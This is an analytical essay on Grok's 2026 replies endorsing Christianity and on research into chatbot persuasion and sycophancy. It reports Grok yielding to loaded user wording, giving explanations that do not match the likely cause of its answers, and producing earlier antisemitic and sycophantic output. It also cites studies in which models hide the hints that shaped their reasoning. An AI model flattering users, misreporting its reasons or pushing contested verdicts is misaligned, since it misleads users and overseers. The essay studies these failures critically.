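Most of the Christians who disliked Grok's endorsement agreed with what it had said about Jesus. People of other religions, or of none, object that X has users of every faith, and a service built into it should not tell some of them that their gods are fake. A second objection is that people who ask Grok about religion may let a machine decide what they believe. This objection would apply even if Grok had endorsed Islam or atheism.

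### Who has objected

The Christian Post described both outrage and celebration on X, but few of the outraged are on record, and statements about this exchange from named Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish or atheist critics are hard to find. This is probably partly because Christian outlets wrote nearly all the early reports, and a Christian magazine, RELEVANT, published a later one, *Sam Altman Is 'Very Uncomfortable' With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026). Others may have objected in replies on X that no reporter collected.

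The Indian case, in which Grok named Sanatan Dharma as the religion it would follow, better shows how people react when Grok seems to favour one faith. According to ThePrint, one account announced that Grok had revealed its "true identity" and added that "Cult religion fanboys are having a meltdown". The celebrations alarmed historians and public intellectuals, who saw Grok as ratifying people's beliefs and supplying false narratives. Part of what people enjoyed was the defeat of other religions, and this harms followers of those religions even if they never ask Grok anything.

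### Telling users that their gods are fake

Grok checks news stories and edits pictures for anyone on X, and its users have not signed up for a Christian service. A Buddhist who relies on it for these tasks may then see the same account write that Jesus is king over the Buddha. A preacher may also call other gods false, but that is part of the job, and the congregation knows which church it is in.

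The word "fake" makes this worse. Most religions imply that some others are mistaken, and their followers live with that, but "fake" suggests fraud. The user chose the word, but Grok repeated it in its first two explanations, when it could have said "other gods" or described what Christians believe.

No single edit would have satisfied everyone who might type that request. A Christian would probably expect the result Grok gave. Many atheists think all gods are imaginary but would keep the founders of religions, and perhaps Jesus too, as human beings who lived. A Muslim might expect Jesus to be removed as a god but kept as a prophet, and many Muslims would not want a picture of a prophet at all. A Hindu might remove only the film and video-game characters. Grok chose one of these results without comment, and so treated the Christian reading as the plain meaning of the words.

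In the terrorist pictures that Rizwan described, the user again supplied a hostile category and Grok decided who belonged in it, based on clothing and appearance. Erasing a living woman because she wears a burqa is more dangerous than erasing a statue or a founder who died centuries ago, but in both cases people saw Grok publicly put a group they might belong to in the wrong category.

Musk could reply that X is a private company and may run a Christian chatbot, as a church may run a bookshop. Few people would dispute that right. Critics could still object to a lack of candour, since xAI advertises truth-seeking and has never described Grok as Christian. If xAI declared Grok Christian, a Hindu or an atheist could choose another chatbot or discount what Grok writes about Jesus.

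### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Other AI companies have written rules for this kind of question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in its public *Model Spec* (2025). Some of the rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users or app developers may change. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi listed the defaults in an early version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum when a user asks for them.

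OpenAI has revised the document several times since. On 18 August 2026, six weeks before the Grok exchange, it clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October, four weeks after the exchange, it reorganised the whole Spec around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduced OpenAI's summary of that revision. OpenAI also adjusted some defaults at the same time, so the older wording about objectivity may have changed.

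Anthropic published a similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on both sides of deep disagreements. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the earth, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly. The company also notes that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers is not the same as endorsing it.

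Neither company gives an example about removing gods from a picture, so applying the rules takes some guesswork. A model that followed OpenAI's rules would have to treat "the fake gods" as a disputed judgement. It could ask which figures the user meant, or make the edit and state that it had read the phrase in a Christian sense. OpenAI's 2025 text mentions a similar problem with a short instruction, in which an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes too much. Anthropic's rules would give a model a further reason not to use the word "fake" in its own voice. If the user wrote instead, "I'm a Christian, please remove everyone except Jesus," either model could make the edit without judging which gods are real.

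The evening question, whether Grok confessed that Jesus is the Son of God, leaves less room for interpretation. Under either company's rules, a model would probably explain what Christians affirm and why, say what historians agree on, and describe where Jews, Muslims and unbelievers differ, rather than open with "Yes". Because OpenAI treats objectivity as a default, a user could still get a wholehearted answer by asking for one written from a Christian point of view, and readers of the whole exchange would know whose view it was.

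These documents describe how the companies want their chatbots to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and a user who pressed ChatGPT or Claude hard enough might get a reply much like Grok's.

### Whether reticence takes a side

Some Christians regard a chatbot's refusal to say "Jesus is Lord" as a position in itself. The reasons companies give for their rules lend this view some support. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It was discussing which instructions a model should obey, but the same values naturally lead to reticence about religion. They suit someone who thinks everyone should work out a faith individually better than they suit someone who believes that God has spoken and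 that people ought to obey.

The legal scholar Stephen Carter made a related complaint in *The Culture of Disbelief* (1993), arguing that American law and politics welcome religion as long as believers treat it like a hobby, something private that makes no claim on anyone else. A model that answers every question about God with "Christians believe" and "Muslims believe" could lead a great many people to see religion the same way.

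The companies also have to decide which religious questions count as contested. If a user asks whether the earth is 6,000 years old, a model that follows Anthropic's rules should answer no, although some Christians believe on religious grounds that it is. If the user asks whether Jesus rose from the dead, the model should describe the disagreement. Someone at the company, or the model itself, has judged that evidence can settle the first question but not the second. Some atheists and some Christian apologists would say evidence can settle both, though they would give opposite answers about the resurrection.

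So the rules do rest on a view of religion, but that doesn't make them as partisan as Grok's answer. Only Christians can agree with "I affirm that Jesus is the Son of God", whereas a Christian, a Muslim and an atheist can all use a chatbot that describes their disagreement fairly, without accepting that the others are right.

In September, Grok said it preferred Taoism and praised its emphasis on nature, balance and inquiry. A Christian who thinks a chatbot should give its verdict on religion has to accept the risk of verdicts like that one, which the next model may give to millions of people. A rule against giving such verdicts protects each faith from a version of Grok that prefers another. Even the Taoism answer was more careful than the October ones because Grok added, according to IBTimes UK, that it was not ranking religions.

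### Altman's post and the dispute over its cause

Sam Altman made the most prominent statement of the second objection in a post on X at 14:18 UTC on 3 October, going by the post's number. He wrote that he was "very uncomfortable" with attempts to give AI models "religious force" or to surrender human judgement to them, and he called this "a real safety issue". In the AI industry, "safety" usually makes people think of cyberattacks or biological weapons, but Altman was applying the word to something that happens in the user's mind. He did not say what had prompted the post.

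The Christian Post connected Altman's post to Grok in its headline and opening sentence. That reading is based on the timing, about 39 hours after Grok's "Yes" on the resurrection, and on the fact that Altman wrote about religion and Grok belongs to a competitor. The newspaper acknowledged that Altman had not explained himself and reported that others attributed the post to something else.

The other reading appeared first, in Berkowitz (2026). *OpenAI's Altman*, which Axios published less than an hour and a half after the post, called the post "a veiled shot at Anthropic". On 29 September The New York Times had reported that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been meeting religious leaders since the previous autumn to discuss whether AI models might be conscious and how to give them good morals. At one point he considered having models make something like a Catholic confession,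 admitting mistakes in a way that shaped their later behaviour. The Christian Post's summary of the report added that Anthropic had courted religious leaders with dinners in San Francisco and handwritten thank-you notes.

Other researchers were already complaining about this. Jon Barron, a scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he was "disturbed" by colleagues who "keep trying to elevate the moral standing of checkpoints and harnesses", meaning saved copies of a model and the software around it. Judging by its ID number, Barron's post went up between 17 and 18 hours before Altman's. Altman's phrase "people trying to" also fits a sustained effort by colleagues better than it fits a chatbot's reply to a stranger.

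Olah argued that models might have experiences, which would give people duties towards them, but having experiences would not make a model's opinions about God more reliable. Treating a chatbot's reply as testimony to Christ is closer to what Altman literally described. On balance, the Anthropic reading has somewhat better support, because people Altman knows were already arguing about Anthropic. Neither reading is based on anything from Altman or someone close to him, and neither company immediately answered Axios's questions.

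The press never settled whether Altman's post was about Grok. IBTimes UK tied the post to Grok in a headline on 8 October. Three days later, its *Sam Altman Repudiates Ascribing 'Religious Force' to AI* (2026) put the same post in the context of the debate over AI consciousness. Altman's warning applies to Grok's statements whether or not he had them in mind. He also had a commercial interest in criticising either rival.

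### Why a machine's confession would not count

The Vatican event at the centre of the Times report concerned Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter setting out teaching for the whole church. In it, Leo addressed artificial intelligence and consciousness. According to The Christian Post's summary, Olah read an advance copy in May 2026 and was ready to pull out of the event, and he and his team urged the pope's advisers to take the possibility of conscious machines more seriously. Their lobbying suggests that Leo had given the idea little weight.

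On 2 October, the day between Grok's "Yes" and Altman's post, Leo said that there is an "ontological difference" between art and what a machine can generate by statistical calculation. He meant that they are different kinds of thing, even if they look alike. "Algorithms lack the spark of humanity," he added. Leo was talking about artists, but by the same reasoning, a creed produced by Grok would not be an act of belief.

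*Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note the Vatican issued in January 2025, had warned that people who long for meaning may turn to AI in place of God, which it called idolatry. The note said AI could be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak or at least gives the illusion of speaking.

Many Protestants reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In a 2019 statement of principles on AI, a group of American evangelical leaders denied that anyone should assign technology human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. The verse behind the evening question also requires belief in the heart, which Christians usually take to involve a change of life. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, defined belief as the mind's act of assenting to divine truth at the command of a will moved by God's grace. A program without a will could not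 meet that definition even if everything it wrote were correct.

Grok wrote that it had no faith or soul, which is consistent with this argument, at least as it applies to Grok. But the argument has no bearing on whether Grok's claims about Jesus are true. A printed Bible has no faith either, and Christians do not trust it less for that. The argument does affect how people should take the first-person wording. "I affirm" and "these circuits will still testify" sound like the words of a witness, so readers may give them more weight than they would give the same sentences in an encyclopedia.

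### Why people defer to chatbots, and how many do

Bernstein's *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, a New York Times essay from January 2026, cites two anthropologists to explain how people respond to chatbots. In 1985 Lucy Suchman described a tendency "to ascribe full intelligence on the basis of partial evidence", and modern chatbots supply far more evidence than the computers she studied. Webb Keane, of the University of Michigan, compared consulting a chatbot to consulting the oracle at Delphi, where a woman spoke for the god Apollo. He thought chatbots differ from prophets in an important way, because the user always starts the conversation and the machine is there to serve. It therefore rarely delivers "hard truths", and users who want approval for an opinion can usually get it.

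The essay also quoted Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard. He linked religious talk about AI to money, since companies seeking trillions of dollars need investors to overcome their scepticism. Keane similarly argued that the more people credit AI with divine abilities, the more powerful the corporations that sell it become. Both men spoke months before Grok's October replies. One man, Musk, controls the corporation that sells Grok.

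People have always taken religious guidance from fallible sources, including fraudulent clergy. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, offers a reason to treat chatbots differently. Over centuries, religious traditions have developed ways to hold spiritual guides to account through clergy, texts and communities. An AI company answers mainly to its owners and customers, and it benefits when people keep coming back.

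It is harder to establish how often people seek such guidance. RAND cites research showing that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion and that one in eight adolescents and young adults ask chatbots for mental health advice, but neither figure measures questions about God. RAND's researchers also analysed 43 cases of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot reinforced delusions. Some of these users believed they were talking to "the universe or a higher power". The cases show that the extreme form of the danger exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers started from people who had already come to harm.

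The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. But later that year, Barna, a polling firm that studies Christianity, found that nearly a third of American adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Around two in five of the youngest adults agreed.

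The two results can both be right. A person may think AI should keep out of religion in general and still trust a particular answer, especially if they have a low opinion of pastors. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is also easier than acting on advice. Altman's "surrender of human judgment" would require people to change a belief or a practice because of a chatbot, and neither survey counted how many had.

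### How far a chatbot can change a belief

Experiments provide firmer evidence on whether chatbots can change minds, though mostly about politics and conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. Some then discussed it for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory. The others talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the first group fell by about 20% on average, such as from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect had not faded two months later.

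This may be the most relevant experiment for religion, because many psychologists had assumed that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs and resist evidence. The model succeeded by answering each person's reasons with specific facts. If religious belief works the same way, a chatbot could greatly strengthen or weaken it. But a conspiracy theory usually involves claims that people can check, and few people's belief in one is tied to a weekly gathering, a family tradition and a hope of heaven.

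Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. Training a model specifically for persuasion raised its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims and got more of those claims wrong.

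That last result bears closely on the second objection. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence, as may have happened in the conspiracy experiment, has used their judgement. They have come closer to surrendering it if they changed their mind because the machine produced many confident claims, some of them false. A measure of opinion change would not distinguish between the two cases.

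Hackenburg's team also found that talking to a model moved opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than reading a short message that a model had written. Most people who saw Grok's October replies read a few sentences in a screenshot. The effect on them was probably smaller than either experiment suggests, and many must have already agreed with Grok or been looking for something to mock.

A chatbot can also be more persuasive when it knows something about its listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate set topics against either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant. xAI's instructions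 for Grok 4 mentioned a tool for reading users' profiles, and profiles on X often state a person's religion.

None of these three experiments tested religious belief. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, came closer, and its results point the other way. The researchers surveyed 398 people at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot gives sermons. People who had watched the robot rated it less credible than others rated a human preacher, and they donated less. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned 239 people to hear a sermon from a priest or a robot, and those who heard the robot were less willing to pass on the message. In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon, and those who were told that an AI program had written it found it less credible, apparently because they doubted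 that a program could think or feel as a person does.

People seem to want preachers to believe what they preach. If that preference is widespread, fewer people will take a chatbot as a spiritual authority than Altman's warning implies. But a preacher asks for commitment, while Grok's users mostly wanted to know whether something was true, and people may trust a machine more readily with that. Researchers could test this by having believers and unbelievers discuss the resurrection with a chatbot, then asking them months later what they believe and whether they still pray. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

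## Whether Grok was following the questions it was asked

Admirers and critics mostly treated the October replies as Grok's own verdict on Christianity. There are at least three possible explanations for the replies. xAI's training or standing instructions may have made the model lean towards Christianity, so that it would have favoured Jesus however people asked. It may have gone along with the wording of each request and what the user seemed to want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Or some small factor may have shaped the first picture, and the model then kept its later answers consistent with it.

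More than one of these explanations can apply. For example, a weak lean might show only when a question is loaded. But consistency cannot explain the picture itself, because Grok had not yet taken a position to be consistent with.

### What "remove the fake gods" takes for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Linguists often test for one by negating the sentence to see whether the assumption remains. "Don't remove the fake gods" takes for granted that the picture contains fake gods, just as the original request does. By replying "Done", Grok accepted that claim without discussing it.

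The request also suggests that at least one of the figures is not fake, since a user who thought they all were could have written "remove the gods". The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. It is weaker than a presupposition because the speaker can cancel it. For example, "remove the fake gods, which means all of them" is odd but not contradictory. Grok followed the suggestion and left someone in, although an empty background would also have satisfied the literal request.

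The wording doesn't name Jesus, but it narrows the choice. "Fake gods" is close to "false gods", an expression English speakers know mainly from the Bible and preaching. Jews and Muslims don't regard any of the figures the press listed as God, so a user who thought one of them was the real God was most likely a Christian who meant Jesus. A model with no leaning of its own could have produced the same picture by predicting what the user wanted, so the picture alone is weak evidence of a leaning.

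### A question that expects a yes

The evening question was whether Grok confessed that Jesus is the Son of God and believed that God raised him from the dead. It is less loaded in one respect, because "believe" leaves open whether the event happened, whereas "realise" would have taken it for granted. The question does presuppose a God who could raise him. It also joins two claims, so a single "yes" covers both.

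The question's closeness to Paul's letter to the Romans probably matters more. When a minister asks something like this at a baptism, everyone present expects a yes, and in most of the text a model learns from where such a question appears, the answer is yes. The wording also suggests that the person asking was a Christian who hoped for that answer, although a sceptic who wanted to embarrass Grok could have typed the same thing.

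Grok can answer no to a yes-or-no question, as it did when Chad Felix Greene asked about Muhammad's Night Journey. But Greene seemed to expect a no, because his question mentioned a winged creature. Grok's answers about Jesus and the Night Journey both match what the questioner seemed to want.

The reply at 10:06 is harder to explain as sycophancy, because Grok disagreed with a user who insisted that there was no evidence that Jesus existed. But almost all historians agree with Grok on that point, and even very sycophantic models sometimes contradict users.

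### A reason that does not fit the picture

At 09:38 Grok defended keeping Jesus by saying that he was historical and the others were "purely mythological". That does not justify removing the founders of other religions. The Catholic Herald did not name those founders, but historians accept that Muhammad and Guru Nanak, for example, existed, and most accept that the Buddha did.

Grok may have meant something narrower, that Jesus was historical and had also claimed to be divine. This would distinguish him from Muhammad, who claimed only to be a prophet. But if Muhammad was never a god of any kind, a request to remove fake gods gave Grok no reason to remove him. The narrower rule would also exempt Caligula, a Roman emperor who, according to ancient writers, demanded worship as a living god. Few people would say that existing and claiming to be divine stops him from being a fake god.

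A simpler rule, to keep the one figure whom Christians worship and remove everyone else, fits everything the press reported about the picture. Grok did not give that as its reason, and it did not mention guessing what the user wanted. The image model may instead have chosen by association, without any rule.

Mismatches like this one are common. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and adds that models are especially unlikely to report cues about what the user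 wants. If Grok kept Jesus because its user sounded Christian, it probably would not have said so.

Written reasoning can affect the answer that follows it. Islam and colleagues took answers that models had changed under pressure from a user, put back the correct reasoning each model had written before the pressure, and let it answer again. On mathematical diagrams, this restored 79.2% of the correct answers, and Grok recovered in almost every case. On pictures of diseased tissue, where a model has less to work out step by step, it restored only 31.4%. Grok's explanation came almost four hours after the picture, so it could not have affected the edit, though it may have affected later replies.

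### What experiments on sycophancy found

The same researchers measured how often models gave up correct answers about pictures when a user asserted a wrong one. They used 462 questions and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly without pressure. Grok-4.2-Reasoning, one of five models in the study, adopted the wrong answer in 36.9% of cases. A flat assertion succeeded most often, at 52.7%, while a user who claimed to be convinced succeeded 24.7% of the time.

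Grok had shown that it could answer these questions, and it had the evidence in front of it. A question about the resurrection has no diagram to check, so sycophancy may be more likely there. In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier had detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate for any subject in the data. Those conversations may often concern a user's own experiences rather than doctrine, and the results for Claude may not apply to Grok.

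Users don't need to claim expertise to influence a model's answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reported that models agreed with an incorrect belief 63.7% of the time, on average, when a user stated it as an opinion. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Whether users described themselves as beginners or as advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. An anonymous account that recites a creed may therefore influence a model about as much as a theologian would.

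The user on 1 October asked a question, however, and questions seem to draw less sycophancy than statements. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each question was also turned into statements of varying confidence, which made 440 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults, though models that were not being tested would have been better graders. Sycophancy was close to zero for questions and about 24 percentage points higher for statements. Statements with "I am convinced that" drew more of it than plain assertions.

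That result is evidence against sycophancy as an explanation of Grok's "Yes", but it isn't decisive, because the researchers' questions gave no sign of what the user believed and a question that paraphrases Romans does. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) describes a test closer to this case, in which 106 models had to answer only yes or no to questions about 20 everyday decisions. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", about a cat's name, agreement was 24 points higher than for the bare question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

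Parikh also tried leading questions. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?" made older models somewhat more likely to agree and many newer ones less likely. Grok roughly fit this pattern, with agreement rising by 5 points in Grok 4.20 and 11 in Grok 4.3, then falling by 3 in Grok 4.7. But nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Parikh concluded that newer models had become resistant to a particular phrasing rather than to leading questions in general. The evening question to Grok did not end with "right?".

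Even among the plain questions in his study, the rate of yes answers varied widely. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but only 31% of the time when the user first listed both names. They said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. The October user asked about Jesus alone. If the pattern for cat names also holds for religion, the same model might have said yes less often to a user who listed several faiths before asking about Jesus.

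These researchers, who measured different things, disagree about how a user's confidence affects a model. Dubois and colleagues measured the tone of long replies and found more sycophancy toward a more certain user. Islam and colleagues measured changes to checkable answers and found that flat assertions had more effect than professions of conviction. Parikh measured forced yes-or-no answers and found more agreement with a hesitant user. All of them found that wording alone can greatly change a model's responses, but none of them tested this with statements of religious belief.

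### Whether Grok was defending its first answer

If the model's input includes the picture of Jesus alone, Grok's own "Done" and a user asking why, the most likely continuation is a defense of the picture. An apology or a retraction was possible, but the user had not asked for one.

Islam and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this explanation, particularly for Grok, which appears to hold on to an answer it has already given in the conversation. In a second version, the user asserted the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one. Grok gave way in 10.8% of cases, down from 36.9% in the first version. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers lost some of Grok's replies in the second version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash became more likely to give way under the same conditions.

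Grok's first answer in that experiment was correct, so it was right to keep it. But *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes several studies in which models accepted a user's false suggestion and compounded the error over later turns. The paper's title is a useful reminder when reading Grok's replies that a model may go along with a user because it is unsure of the answer rather than because it is trying to please.

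The morning replies look like a defence of a fixed conclusion. Grok first claimed "strong contemporary attestation" for Jesus, then admitted that no source from his lifetime names him, but still maintained that he was not a fake god. Someone who had weighed the evidence first would be less likely to get it wrong and keep the conclusion. But a model with a lean towards Christianity might do the same, so the replies don't show whether Grok had such a lean or was following the questions.

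Consistency is a weaker explanation for Grok's evening statement. To defend the picture, Grok only had to maintain that Jesus was not fake, which many people who reject the resurrection would accept. "I affirm that Jesus is the Son of God" went much further, and Grok had been asked for exactly that. The evening question may not have been in the same thread. Grok can search X, so it might have found its own viral posts anyway, but the wording of the question is a more direct explanation.

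### Grok's earlier disputes

Grok's replies had caused controversy several times before, and people usually argued about what xAI had told the model to do and what users had led it to write.

In May 2025, a user on one of Marjorie Taylor Greene's threads asked Grok, "is it true? is she really a Christian?" The word "really" suggested doubt. Grok wrote that the matter was subjective and did not answer yes or no. Grok could therefore decline to give a verdict on a loaded religious question, at least with the model and instructions it had then.

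A sequel shows that even that answer was unsettled. In politicalarena's *An X user on one of Marjorie Taylor Greene's threads asked Grok*, a user describes arguing with Grok that Jesus himself had spoken divisively in defence of the truth, until Grok wrote a formal apology to Greene. The user believed that Grok had realised the scale of its failure. It seems more likely that Grok apologised because, after a long one-sided argument, an apology fitted the conversation. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) similarly reported that a user had asked Grok for its widely shared "apology" for sexualised pictures of minors, while xAI itself had issued nothing. When Grok writes "I regret" or "I affirm", those words may reflect only what a user got it to say.

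In early July 2025, xAI told the @grok account not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. Musk blamed Grok's compliance with users. Grok's own explanation, reported by The Christian Post, was that a "hoax troll account" had baited it and that nobody had programmed it to produce antisemitic tropes. Grok had no way to verify the claim about its programming, because a model cannot inspect how its developers trained it.

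On 12 July xAI apologised and put more of the blame on its own instructions. It wrote that lines telling the model to follow the tone and context of a user's post had led Grok to prioritise earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones. This is the most useful precedent for October because an instruction that doesn't mention religion could still affect religious replies. A model told to match its users' tone will tend to sound Christian when replying to Christians. If the system prompt of October 2026 contained a similar line, xAI's instructions, the users' wording and the earlier posts would all have contributed.

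The incidents also show how much the standard of evidence in Grok's answers can vary. In May 2025, it wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence", according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Historians have extensive primary evidence for that figure. In October 2026, Grok affirmed Jesus's resurrection based on texts that, by its own account, dated from after his lifetime. xAI had replaced the model several times in between, but readers still cannot count on Grok to apply a consistent standard of proof.

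Grok's replies of November 2025 are the closest in subject to those of October 2026. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reported that Grok rated Musk a better role model than Jesus, besides joking about how fast he could rise from the dead. Grok also wrote that he would be better than Hitler at conquering Europe and should have been picked before the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, meaning questions written to trap the model. 404 Media wrote that someone had seemingly reprogrammed Grok to favour him.

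Both explanations have some support. Grok chose the same man in answers about role models, warfare and American football, and one trick of wording would not easily produce all of those answers. However, users were competing to find the most ridiculous answer, and nobody shared the sensible ones. Putting another billionaire's name into the same questions would have helped to show which explanation was right. Eleven months later, Grok placed Jesus above all creation, which makes it hard to see a stable devotion to either man in this record.

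The model that answered on 1 October may still have leaned towards Christianity. The university consortium's 2026 research found that Grok favoured Catholics and Protestants, and any new model or instruction could have introduced a lean. But users' wording had changed Grok's answers often enough that a few replies to loaded questions cannot show that it had one.

### A test that varies the wording

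An experiment could separate the explanations. A researcher would give Grok the original picture in a new conversation, from an account whose profile and earlier posts reveal nothing about religion, and ask for the edit 100 times in each of several wordings. The researcher would then count how often Jesus alone remained. The counts in this table are invented:

| Request | If Grok leans towards Christianity | If Grok follows the wording |
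|---|---|---|
| "Remove the fake gods" | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| "Remove the gods" | 75 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| "Remove the figures nobody worships" | 70 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The request in the first row is the only one anyone is known to have made, and it cannot be used to distinguish between the explanations. "Remove the gods" does not suggest that one god is real. A model that took it literally might remove Jesus too, since Christians worship him as God, or treat him as human and keep him with the other founders, but in neither case would he be the only one left. "Remove the figures nobody worships" should remove Kratos and leave several others, including Jesus. If Jesus were still the only one left most of the time, the wording could not be the reason.

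Real results would probably be less clear-cut. Counts of 90, 40 and 10 would suggest a lean that the word "fake" strengthens. If the first request produced Jesus alone in only 15 runs out of 100, the picture of 1 October was an unusual result that many people happened to see, and there would be little need for either explanation.

Small differences could arise by chance. For two wordings with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each tried $n$ times, the standard error of the difference is

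$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If the rates were 60% and 50%, with 100 runs each, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. A fall from 90% to 5% would be far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, have already run a test of similar design on advice and moral judgements. They put each situation to nine freely downloadable models in eight wordings, among them a neutral one, one that sought reassurance, one that expressed distress and one that asked for an independent judgement. Grok was not among the models. For each situation they took every pair of wordings and calculated the share of pairs in which the model sided with the user under one wording but not the other. If it sided with the user in $m$ wordings out of $K$, that share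 is

$$\frac{m(K-m)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

A model that sides with the user in all eight wordings, or in none, scores 0. One that does so in three scores 15/28, or about 0.54. Huang and colleagues found that some models sided with users almost regardless of wording, while others were moderate on average but changed with the phrasing. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased agreement. For Grok's religious answers, a low score with many affirmations would suggest that Grok leaned toward affirming the belief, while a high score would suggest that its answers depended on the wording.

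Testing for consistency would take a second stage, because Grok has nothing to be consistent with in a new conversation. The researcher would ask the evening question word for word in three situations: with no earlier posts, after only the picture of Jesus, and after only a similar picture of the Buddha that appears to be Grok's own work. Suppose, again with invented counts, that Grok said "Yes" 40 times out of 100 with no earlier posts, 85 times after the picture of Jesus and 15 times after the picture of the Buddha. Grok would then be fitting its answers to whatever it seemed to have done before. If it said "Yes" about 85 times in all three situations, the earlier posts would not matter. Asking "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" as well would show how much of that 85 depended on the creed's wording.

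Outsiders could run a rough version of this test through the @grok account. At the account's 2025 reply rate, they would need around 160 posts to get 100 replies. They would also have to watch for replies in which Grok had searched X and found its own famous picture. xAI could run a much better test, because it can switch off the search and read whatever instruction the language model sent to the image model. It may also still have the model and system prompt that Grok was using on 1 October, without which a test would measure a later Grok.

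## Whether the evidence Grok cited supports what it affirmed

Grok's replies combined four claims that need very different amounts of evidence: that Jesus existed, that his followers reported an empty tomb and said they had seen him alive after his execution, that he rose from the dead, and that he is the Son of God. Nearly all historians accept that he existed, and most accept that some followers believed they had seen him after his death. They disagree about the empty tomb and whether he rose. Someone who believes he rose may still deny that he is divine.

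Grok cited Paul, Josephus and Tacitus only for the first of these claims.

### Paul, Josephus and Tacitus

Paul's letter to the Galatians is the strongest of Grok's three sources, because Paul knew people who had known Jesus. Almost all scholars accept that he wrote it, and most date it between AD 48 and 55, about twenty years after the crucifixion. In the lines Grok cited (1:18–19), Paul recalls going to Jerusalem three years after his conversion, probably in the mid to late 30s AD, staying with Peter for fifteen days, and seeing no other apostle except James, "the Lord's brother". Paul was insisting that he had not got his message from the leaders in Jerusalem, so he had a reason to play these meetings down, but he admitted them anyway and swore in the next verse that he was telling the truth.

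Paul's phrase "the Lord's brother" distinguishes James from Peter. It couldn't do that if it just meant a Christian, as some people who doubt that Jesus existed suggest, because Peter was a Christian too. They point out that Paul calls all believers "brothers", but in 1 Corinthians 9:5 he again lists the Lord's brothers separately from Peter and the other apostles. Many Catholics think James was a cousin or stepbrother of Jesus, which would still mean that Jesus existed.

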